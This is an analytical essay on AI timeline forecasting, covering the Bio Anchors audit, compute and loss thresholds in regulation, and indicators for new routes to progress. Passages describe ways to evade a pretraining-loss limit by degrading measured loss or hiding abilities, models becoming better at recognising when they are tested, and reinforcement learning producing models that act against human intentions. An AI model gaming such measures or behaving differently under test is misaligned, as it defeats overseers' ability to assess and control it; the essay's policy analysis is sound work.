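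How much of the forecast's error came from underestimating algorithmic progress depends on which of the two rates is used. It accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in growth at the audit's rate, but slightly more than half at the lower rate, because training compute also grew almost twice as fast as Cotra assumed. It is the largest error at either rate. The audit's figures better support Alexander's claim that correcting this one number would have made the forecast nearly right.

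Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet test improvements on a transformative model. The adjustment explains about a third of the gap between 30 and 200 percent. The rest came from the study itself, which measured progress on a task that had become easy. Alexander cites later research in which the rate varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

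Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. In an early critique, nostalgebraist pointed out that it came from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra should have used a range of growth rates that could change over time, because fixed rates made the model too confident in its long timelines.

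Cotra also capped algorithmic progress. On the medium-horizon anchor, better methods could reduce the compute needed for training by at most a factor of 1,000. If methods improved threefold each year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years. Someone who corrected the rate to threefold in 2020 but kept the limit would have predicted that algorithmic progress would stop in 2026.

### What the audit cannot test

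Nobody can yet check whether 10<sup>35</sup> operations was a good estimate of the requirement. Alexander finds that using only the middle anchors barely changes the forecast, because the high and low ones cancel out. But this shows only that the average lies near the middle, so all six anchors could still be wrong.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, published by Open Philanthropy, extends Bio Anchors by accounting for AI speeding up AI research. Davidson estimated that going from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them would take 10,000 times more effective compute. In the model's central run, AI becomes able to do all economic work around 2040. Crox's work on the model shows how much this compute requirement matters.

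Crox made two changes to Davidson's model that together moved its forecast to 2030, a date Alexander attributes to Epoch AI's numbers. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research, which cut the estimated requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations. That guess alone moved the date to 2032, so it had a larger effect than the measured growth rates.

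Cotra's median was 2050, which hasn't come yet, so anyone who calls it too late is comparing it with what people expect now. The audit is good evidence that the inputs grew faster than she assumed, but much weaker evidence that correcting them gives the right date.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued that no choice of growth rates could fix the method. The essay is an imaginary dialogue, and Yudkowsky wrote Open Philanthropy's lines as well as his own.

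Yudkowsky's first premise is that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Only the first can be graphed dependably. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, bringing human-level AI. Supercomputers matched it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

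Yudkowsky then argues that knowing how much computation one method needs tells us little about how much another needs. Moravec had no reason to include the computation for a huge training run, because most AI programs of the 1980s had no such run. By the same reasoning, the first AI to reach human level may use computation in a way that makes Cotra's parameter counts and training examples irrelevant.

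Yudkowsky also expects researchers to find methods that need less compute, since they have a strong incentive to look for them. If AI takes until 2040, it will probably be built with a method nobody knew in 2020. Known methods might be enough if it comes in 2025, but then the calculation was wrong anyway.

The remaining premise is that a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot stand in for such changes. Yudkowsky tested this against past cases by assuming that methods become twice as efficient every two to three years. At that rate, a network using only pre-2017 techniques should match GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and a Go program built with 2006 methods should play at professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo. Yudkowsky considers both conclusions absurd. The comparison between LSTMs and Transformers supports his judgement about GPT-2, since the Transformer's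 advantage grows with scale.

From these premises Yudkowsky concludes that Cotra's calculation gives almost no information about the date. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that a method can't be uninformative and also predictably too late. Yudkowsky accepts the point and clarifies that he considers the method uninformative and has other reasons for thinking 2050 is too late.

In the essay, Yudkowsky gave *mixture of experts*, in which a model uses only part of its network for each token, as an example of a method that might need less compute, though he doubted it would lead anywhere. DeepSeek-V3 later used this design. He also suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at around GPT-4's ability. OpenAI's pretraining loss levelled off for a time after GPT-4, but this doesn't test the prediction because developers kept changing their methods.

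### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, acknowledged in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way Bio Anchors assumes, and that a breakthrough could bring it much sooner. Karnofsky values the model for setting loose limits on timelines. If enough computation for even a very wasteful method becomes affordable by 2060, it would be mildly surprising for nobody to have built transformative AI by then, using that method or a cheaper one.

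Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that Cotra also makes this point in the report. She wrote that routes needing less compute make her probabilities too low, especially for later decades. She still treated them as central estimates because other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable training data, push the other way. Yudkowsky answered that the limit exists only if the wasteful method would work at all.

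This defence works for late dates, because an upper limit on the date can still be correct if a faster route appears. But Karnofsky also drew conclusions about early dates, giving at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and finding anything above 50 percent hard to accept. An upper limit on the date can't justify that 50 percent ceiling, which depended partly on a separate judgement that there was no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm within 15 years.

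Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agreed that Cotra's date would be too late if an unknown route appeared, but they disagreed about how soon that was likely to happen. Yudkowsky gave few dates that could be checked, though Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, mentions a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

### Whether the 2024 break was a new paradigm

Alexander argues that as of early 2026 no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred, and that progress still came from more compute and from improvements that can be counted as effective compute. Time horizons did start growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but this affected something Cotra wasn't measuring and was probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. By this account, Yudkowsky was right that AI would come earlier, but the reason was that deep learning progressed quickly,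 not that something replaced it.

Critics answered that reasoning models are such a shift. They improved a great deal while training compute grew much less than between earlier generations, so the relationship between compute and ability that Bio Anchors relied on had changed. A defender of Cotra replied that longer thinking gave the field about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. On that view, the contribution of longer thinking is small compared with the many orders of magnitude gained by scaling up pretraining.

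Ho and colleagues' conversion between capability and training compute gives a rough estimate of the size of the change. Before the break in April 2024, the best models improved as fast as if effective compute were growing about 8-fold a year, close to the audit's 10.7. After the break, the equivalent rate was about 60-fold, a difference of almost 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. The conversion factor is uncertain, so these numbers could easily be far off.

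If they are roughly right, the break had added about one and a half of the twelve orders of magnitude by the time Alexander wrote. That supports the claim that the break does not explain why Cotra's assumptions were already failing before 2024. If the faster rate lasted until 2030, however, it would add about five orders of magnitude, and a compute forecast that left it out would predict dates that are years too late.

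Another criticism is that Cotra might have adjusted other numbers if her model had produced a date that sounded unreasonable in 2020. When she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she changed several assumptions, and none of the changes was a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, so there was room for such adjustments. Alexander thinks this is unlikely, because the study of image recognition was almost the only evidence available. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, recalls changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thinks a framework that can give either date mostly reflects the intuitions of whoever chooses the numbers.

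### A wrong rate, then a missing route

Bio Anchors modeled spending, hardware prices and better methods. It left out the growing length of training runs, but longer runs are another way of using more training compute, which the model is built around. The errors found in the audit therefore come mostly from getting rates wrong rather than from missing a route to progress.

In his essay, Yudkowsky says that even a small change within deep learning would void the calculation if it more than halved the compute needed over two years. The audit's rate of threefold improvement a year compounds to ninefold over two years, so progress passed that threshold without a new paradigm. But with the threshold that low, the objection amounts to saying that Cotra's rate was too slow.

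To the extent that gains since 2024 depend on models thinking longer before they answer, Bio Anchors missed them because they came by a different route. Cotra compared a training requirement with a training budget, so Bio Anchors omits the computation used while answering. One could count reinforcement learning under her term for better methods, although her evidence for that term came from image classifiers. The audit's rate of 3x a year doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed, because it corresponds to the estimate based on pretraining loss, which leaves out post-training.

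### Forecasts that named other routes

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that begins in 2022. In the story, developers fine-tune large models into popular chatbots, then combine many model calls into what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, an early version of scaffolds. By the 2025 chapter, making models bigger is out of fashion, and developers instead run them longer before they answer and use reinforcement learning to train whole bureaucracies to act as agents.

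That is a good description of what began with o1 in late 2024, more than three years after Kokotajlo wrote it. The story also put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models known by the end of that year.

Other parts were wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, at expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The story also describes AI propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on that scale. It gives no probabilities, so nobody can score it as they could Steinhardt's contest, and people remember it partly because it turned out well.

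Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included routes other than training compute in a numerical forecast. *Situational Awareness* (2024) divides progress into training compute, efficiency gains from better algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and efficiency each add about half an order of magnitude a year. Unhobbling includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain of thought, tools and scaffolds. He expected it to turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote employees.

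Aschenbrenner considered longer thinking especially promising. Models of the time could use a few hundred tokens well, which is about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. If they learned to use millions, that would be like a person working for months. Using results from board games, he suggested that 10,000 times more run-time computation might be worth 1,000 times more pretraining. At Jones's rate for Hex, the same increase would be worth about 2,500 times more training. OpenAI released o1 three months after the essay came out.

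Aschenbrenner's estimate for compute looks too high, at least for one leading company. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would reach about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> by 2026. By Kaplan's account, even some of that year's Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. A forecaster who used only the compute trend would have expected those models to be weaker than they were. Aschenbrenner's full forecast allowed for gains from sources other than compute, and its best-known claim, that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still unresolved.

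However, Aschenbrenner didn't convert unhobbling into a yearly rate. He named the right route shortly before it mattered, but readers had to guess how much it would add by 2026. The category is also so broad that it includes almost any gain that didn't come from a larger or more efficient training run, so the forecast could hardly have missed a gain because of the route it took.

### New methods in current models

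Newer forecasting models often start from measured AI performance. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published a timelines model in 2025 that extends METR's time horizon until AI can do the work of the best programmers at AI companies. It then adds the effect of AI speeding up research. According to Alexander, the team guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months.

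The model doesn't predict particular new methods. Instead, its developers put a 45 percent probability on horizons growing faster than exponentially even without help from AI researchers. In their version of that curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, all later ones together take a finite time, and the horizon becomes infinite after

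$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = 10d$$

months. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would be three years.

The shape of the curve makes little difference to short forecasts. Going from METR's 27 hours to two months of full-time work takes about 13 months if the doubling time stays constant and 11 if it shrinks. Ten doublings take 36 months if it stays constant and 23 if it shrinks. A forecaster can therefore allow for some acceleration without knowing its source, but the size of the allowance matters more in longer forecasts.

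One argument for the faster curve is that someone who can do a one-month project needs few new skills to do a two-month one. That is a reason to expect acceleration as tasks get longer, whether or not developers change their methods. But if the recent speed-up came from adopting reinforcement learning on a large scale, which companies can do only once, the curve would overestimate the pace of future progress.

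Crox instead accounted for new methods by raising the rate of algorithmic progress. He wrote that if reasoning models had increased that rate from 3 to 10 times a year, the world might look most like the aggressive scenario in his update of Davidson's model, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026. AI could not do this by early December 2026, although capabilities had sped up and Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress had risen to about 10 times a year. A forecaster who had correctly allowed for reasoning models would still have been too early if they had relied on the scenario's other assumptions about how much effective compute full automation requires.

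## Laws and proposed limits tied to a single measure

Governments have begun to write forecasts based on training compute into law. A rule of this kind imposes duties on every model trained with more than a certain number of operations. It is based on the assumption that models above that threshold are capable enough to need oversight and models below it are not. If a model below the threshold becomes just as capable by another route, the rule misses it for the same reason a compute-based forecast would.

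### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both use a threshold based on a single measure.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Status above it | Regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk" | The model is a "frontier model" |
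| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| Does later training count? | Yes, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | Yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
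| Other ways to cover a model | The Commission can designate it | None |
| Revision | The Commission can change the threshold | The legislature must amend the law; a state department recommends changes by 1 January 2027 and yearly after that |

The EU has more ways to correct a bad forecast than California, where coverage depends only on a model's compute. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk because of its benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools or number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception and poses no such risk.

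Both laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but a relatively small number of operations can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run, which raised its model's competition score about fivefold, took about 101,000 GPU-hours. Even if each chip had run at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly its maximum, the run would have added less than 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 0.4 percent of California's threshold. Neither law counts the computation a model uses after release, so letting a model think for longer doesn't bring it closer to either threshold.

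### Frontier models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

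The models below 10<sup>26</sup> are not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are, so the law does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases one. Anthropic still has duties as a company if any of its other models passes the threshold, which Fable 5 would if Nesov's guess of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> is right. But a company that matched Anthropic's smaller models and never trained a larger one would have no duties under the law.

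The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of these models, though Kaplan's statement doesn't establish how many. The EU threshold could soon have the same problem. If methods become 10 times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model from 2026 with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2027. At 3 times a year, the same reduction would take about two years.

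If SB 53 misses a model, the main loss is information, because the law doesn't forbid anyone to train or release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, California's governor published recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI developers, which would make coverage depend less on compute. The governor-elect promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

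### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when the model can't yet be tested. Because compute is expensive, a threshold spares small developers. Outsiders can also check a reported figure against chips, electricity use and cloud records. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only to select models for closer examination, then choose safety measures after testing what those models can do.

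A threshold used as a first filter can be wrong about many models and still be useful, provided that most of its mistakes are false alarms. The developer of a weak model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, and later tests can clear the model. But a dangerous model below the threshold might never be tested. Better methods make such misses more common, because they let developers build more capable models without reaching the threshold.

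Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She cited small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the older Falcon 180B. The Llama model took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Hooker also pointed to gains from better data, post-training and computation at run time, a few months before OpenAI released o1. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

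Kaplan's disclosure supports Hooker's warning about fixed thresholds. It doesn't refute Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a filter, since a regulator could lower the threshold. But a threshold that has to fall by a factor of 3 to 10 each year would soon cover models that universities and small companies can afford to train, and would lose the advantage of sparing those developers.

Regulators might instead try to slow improvements in methods by restricting the compute available for research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how well this would work on 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the speed of the hardware. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>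 operations on a single machine with eight chips. California's threshold is 2.5 million times higher. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

Barnett then counted how many of the experiments would have fit under each of two compute caps. About half could have been run with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with eight H100s, a common AI chip. The thresholds in force are far looser than either cap and don't restrict experiments.

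The count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method holds up at scale, so the research took more compute than the count suggests. But researchers under a cap would probably have used their compute more carefully. The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Hoffmann and colleagues' corrected scaling law mattered more than most, and the tighter cap would have ruled out their experiment, because training Chinchilla alone took hundreds of times as much compute as GPT-2.

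Leaving out the negligible cases, the compute used in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take around 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But Barnett studied only pretraining, so the results don't measure the compute needed to discover better reinforcement learning or scaffolds.

backslashN draws a worrying conclusion from Kaplan's figure for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models take less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10<sup>26</sup>. At 40 percent of their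 rated speed, 25,000 H100s would need about four months for that, which is hard to hide today but will get easier as methods improve.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's November article presented OpenAI's loss curve and proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki gives one example of such a milestone, a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects current auditing methods to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to become better at recognising when people are testing them.

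Loss has one clear advantage over training compute because it usually falls when a developer finds a better architecture or better text, while compute doesn't change. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Kaplan's disclosure supports this, since a limit on loss could have stopped some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier and that a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have let through.

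Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The first is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit that stopped o3 would already have stopped GPT-4.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. For example, it could blend the model's predictions with random guessing by multiplying each probability by 0.9 and spreading the remaining 10 percent equally over all tokens. The loss would rise by up to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is more than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The most likely next token would stay the same, so a model that always chose it would write the same answers.

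An auditor would easily catch that trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are more concerned about changes that could have an honest purpose. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, split text in an unusual way, or add data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden, but even then it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

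Some distortions can arise without bad intent. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If one company uses 30 percent more tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 0.69, which is within the range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

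Loss is a better guide than compute to how good a base model is, but it is easier to misreport. A developer can raise its measured loss just by making its model look worse on a test, whereas lowering training compute without losing capability requires a better method. Davidmanheim still thinks loss would be harder to game than most other plausible measures. This seems right if the alternative is a benchmark, on which a model could give wrong answers on purpose.

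### How a limit changes what the measure predicts

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more work into reinforcement learning. The cap on run-time computing in poker's annual competition similarly helped steer researchers away from search. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

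An incomplete measure can forecast well as long as the progress it leaves out keeps pace with the progress it includes. In Ivanov's sample, the best open models gained 13.3 index points a year, of which about 6.9 did not depend on lower loss. A forecaster who noted how many points had accompanied each past drop in loss could have predicted the whole gain without knowing about reinforcement learning.

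A limit breaks that relationship. Once developers stop lowering their loss, the same forecaster expects no further gain, but the models still improve by about 6.9 points a year. If developers recover half of the lost 6.4 points by moving their pretraining researchers and compute to other methods, the models improve by about 10 points a year. The measure is therefore least accurate when regulators rely on it most. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control.

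Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result for open models applies to the leading closed ones. Ivanov acknowledges that it may not, especially once a cap has made post-training and run-time computation the only ways to make progress. The estimate comes from years when developers could also improve their base models. In one respect, it could understate how much a cap would slow progress, because reinforcement learning may run out of easy gains on a base model that never improves.

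Developers could also keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) lists this as another of Anthropic's concerns about a limit on pretraining. Larsen and colleagues warn that rivals could steal the unused methods, and that a company could catch up very quickly once it broke the limit or the limit ended. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog of pretraining improvements, the sharp fall in its loss in 2026 was a catch-up of this kind.

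Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on loss, preferably with a reasonable third party judging compliance. They think it would gain some time, that people would probably notice blatant cheating, and that developers could add restrictions on other routes later. They also find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, in which case the limit would do little by itself. In the forum discussion of Pachocki's proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any limit based on models' capabilities and would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several.

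How hard developers try to get around a measure depends on what it triggers. SB 53 requires reports and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, while a leading training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies would redesign such a run to avoid reporting, and there is no evidence that Anthropic kept its models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations for that reason. The problem with California's threshold has therefore mostly been ordinary forecasting error, as methods improved while the number stayed fixed. A limit that stopped a company from training its next model would give it a much stronger reason to look for another route.

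## Ways to keep a set of indicators open to other routes

Nobody can list every future route to better AI, but some indicators would react even to an unlisted one. Researchers have proposed several such indicators, some for forecasting and some for regulation. We can test them against three past changes: chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, reasoning models in 2024, and the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. An indicator gives *warning* if it moves before a released model shows the gain. If it moves only afterwards, it registers the gain but leaves less time to act.

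### Results at a recorded cost

Outcome indicators are open to any route because they don't depend on how a model got its score, but most of them don't record how much was spent to get it. METR's time horizon has no fixed budget for tokens or experiments, so a model may reach a longer horizon partly because someone paid for it to work longer.

In July 2026 METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, an indicator that includes cost. It applies to problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, and compares how much people and an AI agent improve that score for the same amount of money. Agents currently improve it quickly on a small budget and then stall, while people keep finding improvements. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up with the agent, so the agent is better value below it.

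METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Estimates from two prolific contributors imply that each 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then started agents from a record of about 86 seconds and let them spend more than $10,000. The agents' horizons were between zero and $3,000. At the top of that range, the agent made an improvement of about 1.2 percent, which would have cost $3,000 in human work.

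The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from picking out lucky runs, and they vanished when METR timed the models' final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so an indicator that counted only tokens or working time would have left out most of the cost of these improvements.

An expenditure horizon can't reveal a new route in advance, because METR can test a model only after someone builds it. It would have captured chain of thought well, since the technique raised both the score and the cost of each answer, which a chart of score against cost would show. Ordinary outcome indicators also picked up reasoning models quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, a month after the first reasoning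 model came out.

Recording the cost might have helped most with the change in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a break. If better base models need less reasoning to reach the same score, the cost of reaching a given score should have dropped even though the top scores stayed on trend. Researchers could check this by comparing models from before and after February 2026.

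METR's trial covers one small problem, and its estimate of human costs is very uncertain. It tested agents working alone, although people and agents together may do better than either alone. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on NanoGPT, and such training would distort the result. The indicator would also stop working if agents became better value than people at every budget, because the curves would no longer cross. METR would then report the effective price of each 1 percent of improvement from agents.

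### How companies divide their compute

Input indicators could in principle cover every route if companies reported what they put into each one. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

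Anthropic's first figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and work driven by AI used about 12 percent. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate starts from a sample of about 15,000 tasks and relies on the company's own Claude models to judge how automated each kind of task was.

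Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how outsiders could verify such reports:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as the model, code and data.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks.
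4. An outside auditor checks them.

Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that use computers outside the log, or that label capabilities research as something else. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat.

The scheme is meant to verify a slowdown, so its categories are too coarse to reveal a new route. "Capabilities R&D" covers training runs, data generation and experiments. If a company moved half of its compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the published total might not change. The logs would contain enough detail for an auditor to break down the total by route, but the proposal doesn't include this breakdown.

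Even a compute report broken down by route would have missed chain of thought, which needed no training. It might also have missed reasoning models. Before those models, post-training used so little compute that tripling it would have raised its share only from about 1 to 3 percent, which is smaller than the auditing error. The growth rate would have been a better signal than the share, because a small category that keeps tripling soon becomes large.

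Allocation data would probably have worked best in 2026. The largest training runs last three or four months, so fortnightly reports would have shown a big pretraining run well before the model's release. They would have missed improvements in data or methods that needed little extra compute.

The same data could help settle what caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR thinks that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

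$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If research compute stays fixed, AI has to multiply effective labour by 2<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 3.5, to double the rate of progress. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

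Outsiders can estimate only a company's total compute spending. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving customers.

### Disagreement between indicators

A forecaster who already tracks loss and benchmark scores can, with little extra work, check whether the past relationship between them still holds. The forecaster fits that relationship, uses it to predict each new model's score from its loss, and records the gap between the predicted and actual scores. A large gap means that something other than loss changed, which could be a new route to progress or a change in measurement.

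OpenAI's o1 would have produced a large gap, since it scored far above GPT-4o with the same loss. So would chain of thought, which raises a model's score without changing its loss. In both cases, the gap would have appeared only once the new method was in use. Nobody outside OpenAI could have computed the gap for o1 in 2024, because the company didn't publish the loss figures until two years later.

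In 2026 the two indicators disagreed in the opposite direction. Loss fell much faster, while capability kept improving at its old pace. OpenAI had also trained unreleased models with even lower losses, so the disagreement could be an early warning that capability will speed up too. It could also reflect a weaker link between loss and capability, or a flaw in OpenAI's test. By early December there was no way to tell which explanation was right.

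Other disagreements have causes unrelated to routes. METR estimates that Anthropic's index scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but the figure is 1.4 for models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

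Open-weight models suit this check best, because anyone can measure their loss on any text, as Ivanov did. They trail the leading closed models by some months, so the check would usually confirm a new route after it had appeared in closed models.

### A chance of a break in the trend

A forecaster can also accept that the next route will arrive unseen and give it a probability. Suppose that time horizons double every seven months. Two years contain 24/7, or about 3.4, doublings, so the horizon grows about 11-fold. Now add a 25 percent chance each year that some new method permanently halves the doubling time, and assume for simplicity that this can happen only once. If it happens after *T* months, growth over the two years is

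$$2^{T/7} \times 2^{(24-T)/3.5} = 2^{(48-T)/7}$$

The chance of two years without a break is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent. Because this is more than half, the median forecast is still 11-fold. But there is a 10 percent chance that the break comes within the first 4.4 months, which would make growth at least 75-fold. The same calculation works for other periods.

| Length of forecast | Growth with no break | Median with a possible break | 90th percentile with a possible break |
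|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 11-fold | 75-fold |
| 5 years | 380-fold | 8,300-fold | 94,000-fold |

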